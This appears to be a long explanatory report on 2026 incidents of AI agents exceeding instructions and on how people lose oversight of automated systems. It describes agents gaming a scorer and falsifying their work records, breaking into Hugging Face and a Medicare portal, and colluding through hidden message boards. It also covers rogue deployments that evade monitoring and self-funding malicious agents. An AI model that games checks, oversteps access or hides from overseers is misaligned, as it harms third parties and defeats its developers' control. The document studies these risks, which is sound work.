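The agent also had tools for finding more unprotected models and leaked access keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* quotes Symantec, which inferred "a design meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". The agent would use the stolen models for its reasoning, while the mined cryptocurrency would presumably go to the operators. So Skynet had human owners, who wrote it, launched it and expected to profit from it.

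Nobody has shown that the design works. The decoy did not run any of the attack tools. Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) says that 100,000 steps is a limit the operators set, not a number anyone observed. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers have no evidence that the agent has been used in real large-scale attacks. TechRadar's summary says that the agent installed miners and recruited new AI systems, but also that Symantec gave no number of victims.

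AI agents may have plenty of models to hijack. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models. About half could carry out actions as well as produce text. Many of the servers probably run models too weak to direct a break-in, so an agent like Skynet could use far fewer than 175,000.

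Skynet's design also has a weakness that an agent with its own processor would avoid. It has to send its instructions to strangers' machines, and some of those may belong to security companies, which is how Symantec got a copy.

Ordinary thefts of AI access give a rough idea of how long stolen compute lasts. In one case that Google's researchers investigated, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly a million dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In another, described in Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (2026), an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before usage limits slowed them.

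Thieves of this kind resell the access, so they take as much as they can before the victim notices. An agent that stole only to keep itself running would have no reason to do that. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, about 2,000 times the $48 that one copy in the example needs. A large company might not notice an extra $48 a day for months. We therefore can't infer much about how soon victims would find such an agent from how quickly they cut off these thieves.

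An agent with a little money could also buy access from the thieves. One underground service charges about $60 a month, or $2 a day, for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. Even the blog-writing agent could afford that. But an agent would lose access whenever victims revoked the stolen keys, and Help Net Security reports that the service has announced several outages.

### Could ownerless agents be shut out of most processors?

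Air and colleagues warn that a self-replicating agent could become a growing population "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down". Each machine the agents ran on would still have an owner who could switch it off. The dispute is about how many machines such agents could get and keep.

One commenter on Segerie's post thought that AI systems without a human owner would remain marginal, operating at the fringes of society while people tried to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool the police. In the example above, 100,000 copies would cost $4.8 million a day to run, which would be hard to hide. The commenter worried more about misaligned models that people deploy deliberately, including for sensitive work.

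The opposing argument is that excluding AI agents from computing power completely would be extremely difficult. People own gaming cards and data-centre chips all over the world, and nobody keeps track of them all. Agents could buy or rent chips through intermediaries, and they could run in many separate groups so that finding one would not expose the others. Some countries might also keep their rules loose to attract business.

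This argument doesn't require agents to keep access to most of the world's processors, and its more careful defenders accept that they probably wouldn't. The main disagreement is about whether a few surviving agents would matter. An agent with a few hundred chips could hardly compete with a large AI company, but it could commit fraud, and it might be very hard to remove. Segerie argues that an agent able to pay for its own computing and evade detection would only have to survive in one place to spread again. Code Red did return from a handful of machines, but only because most copies could still find new targets. If *g* stayed negative, the surviving population would shrink.

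Centralised control could eliminate self-sovereign agents, because a population that keeps shrinking eventually disappears. Qu and colleagues' claim that such control affects how common these agents are, not whether they exist, is therefore too simple. In the example, tripling the cost of setting up a copy turns growth into decline, and strict identity checks on every rental might do that if agents had to pay people to get past them. Cutting off the providers that agents depend on would affect *c* and *d* instead. The claim holds better for agents in places that the controls don't reach and for agents with large savings.

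Neither side estimates how many processors a customer can rent without proving who they are. If the number is small, a few hosts could prevent most anonymous rentals by checking their customers' identities. If it is large, even a country with strict rules would have to rely on finding the agents after they had started running.

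## The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

During 2026, agents run by several AI companies got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. The companies usually found out late, sometimes after the victim or a group of volunteers had noticed, and sometimes weeks later while reviewing old records. The four best-documented cases became public between July and October.

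### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

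Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because agents could not use the weakness to get the flag. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board inside an internal service that the agents used to install software. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

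Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not use these flags because they expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days working together to fool the scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

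According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

Accounts of the breach give different starting dates because they count from different events. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July. One agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, and agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The attack continued until 13 July, so it lasted about two days, while the message board lasted about five.

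Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI investigated an alert about agents on its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and Hugging Face said it had already done so.

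OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the research model's whole family, but it found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had started leaving each other notes in May, during training. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, and tightened its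 settings. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

METR's account is the best outside evidence on the breach, but OpenAI set limits on it. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The message count is therefore more reliable than the conclusions about why the agents acted as they did.

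### Public wikis and other websites

In early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were involved. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents communicated through a public wiki.

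These agents had a different task from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They had to find information on the web within a time limit. Forkast reports that OpenAI allowed them to read websites but not write to them. They wrote to the wiki anyway, sharing answers and telling each other which questions were coming up.

Researchers soon found traces of the agents on other sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also used other people's access keys to collect crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, so the keys only got the agents around limits on automated access. By 10 September, a second group of volunteers, the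 Swarmchasers, had linked at least 14 websites to the agents.

Agents edited the chemistry wiki from May to July, although each had only a short time for its task. It is unclear whether OpenAI stopped the edits or the tests finished.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked a single agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, where it ran commands, read internal files, retrieved non-public statistics and saved a small test file.

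OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Dinheiro Vivo writes that the agent saw credentials, but OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of this.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates it to 19 June. Both dates are right because it happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

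Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI had identified it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. The agent had presumably stopped long before then, when its run ended.

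At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. People therefore know the details of only a small share of the cases.

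### The fleet on Tencent's cloud

Between 28 September and 8 October, agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud tried to find out which entrance most people use at particular zoos, parks, museums and hospitals. They sought the answers on Amap, a map service that belongs to Tencent's rival Alibaba and blocks automated requests. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 recorded attempts, while other reports say more than 2,600. Most attempts failed, but TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that the agents got real data with an access key that another company had left in public code.

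The fleet was small. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that four to eight runs were active at once on the busiest day, with a peak of 14, and that each run dealt with one place. The Swarmchasers, who discovered the fleet, found no evidence that the runs coordinated.

The volunteers published their first findings on 4 October, while the agents were still working, and then saw signs that some agents had read the findings. So they added text to their page, invisible to human readers, that offered agents help with fetching data. This was a mild form of prompt injection. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* describes how agents began writing to the volunteers on 7 October. The episode shows that agents with web access can come across what people publish about catching them.

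Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, had found no deliberate targeting, and was tightening its network controls. As with the wikis, it is unclear whether someone stopped the agents or their tests ended.

### Did any agent escape?

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On a plain reading of those labels, an agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system without permission, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its operator put it in. It fully escapes when it runs somewhere its developer and operator can't shut it down. In insider infiltration, an agent misuses its position inside an organisation to gain power there.

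| Case | Breaking out | Breaking in | Full escape | Insider infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, administrator access at OpenAI |
| Wikis | Partly, by writing where they could only read | Not shown, though agents used other people's keys | No | No |
| Medicare | Not shown | Yes | No | No |
| Tencent | No | Tried, but reached no private systems | No | No |

An agent can break into outside systems without escaping its own environment if its operator has left it connected to the internet. This happened in a test by the security company Irregular, where a setup error gave an OpenAI model internet access. Willison (2026) reports that the name of the test's fictional target was also the address of a real website, so the model attacked that website. Sophos reports that Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had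 broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

There is no evidence in any of these cases that an AI model ran on compute its developer or operator could not switch off. The Hugging Face attack came closest. Agents left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and they also ran code in a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI could not have switched off those machines, although their owners could. The program only carried out commands, while the models that decided what to do next ran on OpenAI's processors the whole time. OpenAI's description of what agents took from its own systems lists access tokens and signing keys, but not model weights.

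Unlike Conficker, the program on Hugging Face's servers could not keep spreading without instructions, so it was idle once the agents' runs had ended.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. None of the earlier agents had to be running. A company that stops a group of agents therefore also has to find what they left behind, or the next group may use it.

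In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, warns that an agent could move to rented or hijacked outside processors and spread from there. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls this kind of spread completely unrealistic because today's most capable models need huge data centres. He says he would take it more seriously if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. There is now laboratory evidence that small open-weight models can, but his point about hardware still holds for the models that broke into Hugging Face.

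OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but it did not learn that they were involved until a week after the attack ended.

### Hidden deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company can already use many processors, so it might not need to escape. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on a company's computers without the company's permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI cooperated with METR. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, explains the findings.

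METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a very small rogue deployment. The motive can be as ordinary as finishing a task, since taking more compute may help an agent that has nearly used up its budget. Agents have the opportunity because they often have the same permissions as the employee they work for, which can include starting jobs on the company's processors. David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic for the study, playing an "evil Claude", and found that an agent might get enough unwatched compute to run about one copy of a frontier model.

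Keeping such a deployment going would be much harder. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions and any of them could expose it. Agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring from 16 that would not. An agent would also struggle to copy the model's weights out of the company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both require two people to approve access to weights.

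METR also tested whether a model could make money. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access in each of four runs, and it earned nothing. This is better evidence about whether models can fund themselves than one person's blog-writing agent, although four days is a short time to start a business.

The Hugging Face incident tested some of these conclusions two months later. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June and kept it until 5 July, which fits Rein's estimate of days or weeks. Staff saw what the agents were doing on the second day and let the test go on, so the agents didn't last that long by hiding well. Rob Wiblin, who presents the video, says that hiding is hard as long as the company cares and is paying attention, a condition OpenAI did not meet for part of that summer.

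### A warning, or careless engineering?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to The Indian Express. Stuart Russell considers it a loss of control. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Some people argue from these incidents that if agents will do this much that nobody asked for to pass a test, more capable agents might do it to get around people who are trying to stop them. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they organised themselves into projects with hundreds of members. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging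 Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Of the 1,200 agents, 500 did not join the attack, but METR says that the vast majority of those using the board at the time took part. Most of the others were probably no longer running or had not yet started, so the overall share that joined can make the agents look more reluctant than they were.

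Other researchers blame OpenAI's engineering. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia, told Gulf News that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." He called the security of the sandboxes extremely lax and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, described the attack as negligence. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

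Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), named after the 1983 film, argues more generally that software pursuing a fixed objective will try every option its makers haven't ruled out, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. On this view, calling the agents "rogue" hides the fact that the companies could have set limits and didn't.

Much of the evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let them share login details for an internal service, and trained the research model to persist and collaborate. The research model had access to an earlier message board and a way onto the internet during training, so it may well have learned that using them helped. Staff also decided not to stop the test after the alert in June.

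OpenAI told its agents to attack test programs, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Walsh therefore goes too far in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* when he says of the agent, "It was told to do it, and it did it." The "War Games" argument doesn't fit perfectly either, because OpenAI had set limits on internet access and contact between agents. The limits were badly enforced, and the agents' training evidently had not taught them to respect a limit that kept them from getting a passing score.

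Reading the incidents as a warning has weaknesses too. The agents tried to deceive a scoring program, but there is no sign that they tried to stop OpenAI from shutting them down. They were also still working on the tasks they had been given, though in strange ways. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in an essay summarised by The Indian Express, and they don't think the incidents show humans losing control of AI. But they did conclude that companies were worse at basic controls than they had expected.

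The agents tried to get out because of their training and succeeded because security was poor, so the two readings mostly explain different things. OpenAI was responsible for both the training and the security. The phrase "warning shot" is convenient for OpenAI, which was also running the test. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, argues that companies describe AI as autonomous and surprising when it does something spectacular, and as a misused tool when the harm is mundane.

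### What each reading predicts

If careless engineering is the main cause, most incidents should stop once companies build better sandboxes, remove impossible tasks and act on alerts. The rest should occur where an agent can't get what its task requires and nobody is watching closely. We should also expect agents to stop when their tasks end, and a more capable model to stay inside a well-built sandbox.

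If the incidents are a warning of lost control, better security would probably help only for a while, because stronger models would get past barriers that stopped weaker ones. Incidents would probably also occur at companies with good security. Eventually, agents would probably start hiding from the people who supervise them, resisting shutdown, or continuing to act after their tasks are over.

According to a similar list in The Indian Express, a stronger claim of lost control would need evidence that agents pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls. There is no good evidence of the first two in these cases. OpenAI's agents arguably did the third, since they got around the company's controls in May and June, and again in July after the company had tightened them. But the July repairs were hasty, so this is weak evidence of how agents would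 do against serious defences.

The Medicare and Tencent cases suggest that agents can break rules without being told to hack, since those agents were looking up spending figures and zoo entrances. But in both cases the agents could not get the data by permitted means, and the engineering reading predicts rule-breaking in that situation.

OpenAI's record since the summer gives some support to each side. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had taken 83 days to send the email. Better engineering seems to have made the company much faster at noticing and reporting a break-in, but it did not prevent the New South Wales hack, if that hack was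 as recent as Kwon's account suggests.

A lack of new incidents late in 2026 would not prove that the problem had been solved, because OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September, and agents can't break into systems while they aren't running.

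## How people lose oversight of systems they still run

Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw that agents were using a message board and let the test go on. They could have stopped it but saw no reason to. This becomes normal in passive loss of control, where people delegate so much that oversight stops working. That can happen because a system takes more actions than people can review or acts faster than they can react, or because people can't judge its work or have stopped questioning it.

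### More actions than people can review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, such as sending an email, changing a booking or editing a file. If a person needs one minute to check each action, checking a day's 200,000 actions takes 3,333 hours. The company would need about 417 reviewers working eight hours every day, or nearly 600 on staff if each worked a five-day week. One minute may be enough to check that a refund went to the right customer, but it is far too short for most changes to software.

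With only 300 reviewers, the queue would grow by 56,000 actions a day. The company could slow the agents down, or the reviewers could keep up by spending 43 seconds on each action instead of a minute. A hundred reviewers could keep up by spending 14 seconds on each. The standard of review would fall without anyone deciding to lower it, and the records would still list a human approval for every action.

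Checking a random sample takes far fewer people, and about four could review 1% of the actions. The figures in the table hold only if these reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions a day | Missed a day, on average | Chance that the day's sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,980 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 198 | 87% |
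| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 18% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |

Sampling is a good way to discover a recurring fault. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewers have a 98% chance of seeing one within two days, and they can then look for the rest. But sampling prevents almost none of the harm in the meantime. It is nearly useless against a single disastrous action, such as deleting the company's only backup, which has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

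The company could instead have software choose which actions people review. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. With 200 harmful actions a day, it would flag 180 of them and about 2,000 harmless ones. Four or five people could review all of these. The monitor would miss 20 harmful actions, compared with 198 for the random sample. However, eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms, so reviewers may well get used to dismissing flags and dismiss a harmful action too.

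### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

In financial markets, software controlled fast, consequential decisions long before AI agents existed. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the official finding that the program was programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

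This rule was dangerous because the selling program counted every trade as volume, even when the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program could then sell nine per cent of that volume, or about 2,400 more contracts.

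| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 p.m. | The E-mini starts to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software halts E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 p.m. | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

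In the four and a half minutes before the halt, the price fell by more than 5%, according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Traders could see the fall because the market published prices and the nearest buy and sell orders in real time. It did not publish who had placed the orders, so traders could not see that one fund's program was behind so much of the selling.

The fund's staff knew about the program and could presumably have cancelled it, but they would have had to connect it with the fall within minutes. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the program traded with no human participation. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

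Supervisors at the high-frequency firms might not have noticed anything wrong with their software either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms did not change how they traded the E-mini when prices fell. The firms and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash came from interactions among many programs, each of which could look normal to the people responsible for it.

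An automatic rule stopped the fall without anyone having to work out the cause first. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halts trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could place or cancel orders, but no trades went through.

The halt covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By November, regulators had begun to close this gap with a trial rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes, according to a speaker at a joint committee meeting that month (CFTC, 2010). The committee thought the five-second halt had worked well in May but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan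 to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such automatic stop where it needed one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's order-routing software still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the function. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders without stopping if anything activated it.

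In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders and missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The eighth server still had the old software, so the setting still switched on Power Peg there.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

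After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the trouble at once, because a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected leftover trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

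Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began using Power Peg as well. The SEC's order does not specify which step stopped the trades.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the disaster almost immediately. Knight already had such a block for some of another trading group's strategies.

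Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in a live market. This cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could go wrong in a similar way.

Most AI agents act much more slowly than Knight's servers did. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example together take about 2.3 actions a second, so the number of actions would usually be a bigger problem than their speed. But if their company needed 45 minutes to react, the agents would take about 6,250 more actions in that time. Those actions could also be harder to understand than Knight's trades, which all resulted from the same fault.

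### Reviewers who can't judge or no longer question

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. A reviewer with this bias may approve a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Experiments suggest that automation bias depends partly on whether people feel accountable for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less bias. A person who approves one item in a queue of thousands probably doesn't feel very accountable for it, when an agent wrote it and a second person may approve it too.

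Using AI can also weaken the skills people need for reviewing. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they were not significantly faster. The participants were learning something new, so the effect may be smaller for experts reviewing code they know well. But Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes systems harder to oversee because the overseers' abilities decline.

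Even a company that could afford to check every action could miss harmful ones. If 417 reviewers looked at all 200,000 actions a day but recognised only half of the 200 harmful ones, 100 a day would still get through. A second, independent check that also caught half would cut that to 50. But if both reviewers approved the same actions because they trusted the AI, the second check would catch almost nothing more.

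### Code review under an AI mandate

The best evidence on what happens to review in practice comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

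Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In their main estimate, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

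The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were 310 by the end. The number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, although people did not review less in total. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

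A reviewer may have read a change even if they approved it without comment. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also received slightly more human comments than comparable ones, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. Reviewers at this company evidently still questioned AI-written code, but they didn't have time to do so for much of it.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring about obvious faults but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were looking. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limits on its spending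 on AI tools, so other companies may well see smaller gains in output.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

AI companies may be further along. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google also report shares of 75% or more.

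The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. It is a better guide to how much code needs review. If checking a colleague's code took an hour a day in 2024, checking eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

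Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This suggests that automated review is a useful addition to human review, though it would have missed the other two thirds. The test doesn't show that Claude reviews better than people, because it used only bugs that people had already missed. If Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may make some mistakes that it also tends to miss in review.

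Claude's role in research is growing too. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026 it "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. They point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

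Anthropic says its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and it treats this as a sign that Claude's code works. Better code probably explains much of the decline, because Claude has also improved on tests with fixed answers. But the correction rate would also fall if staff were checking less. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by planting known errors in some of Claude's work and counting how many its engineers find.

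### Supervising limits and results instead

Managers oversee their staff without checking everything they do. They set budgets, decide who may sign what, and judge the results. People could oversee AI agents in the same way, which would make the 417 reviewers unnecessary. Stix and colleagues recommend much of this approach. They would give a system only the permissions its task requires, and they would consider every action that access to a resource makes possible before granting it.

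This works best when software can measure the harm and block an action before it takes effect. Examples include limits on spending and on the number of emails sent or files deleted. These limits work however fast the system acts, and people can set them calmly in advance. The exchange's halt in 2010 was such a limit, and Knight needed one too.

Limits fail when they measure the wrong thing. The fund's program in the Flash Crash was limited to 9% of trading volume, but it kept selling as the market collapsed because nobody had set a minimum price. Knight had a rule against orders priced too far from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including all 212 that caused the damage. A company that limits each agent's spending also needs a limit for the whole group, because a thousand agents that may each spend 500 euros without asking can together spend half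 a million.

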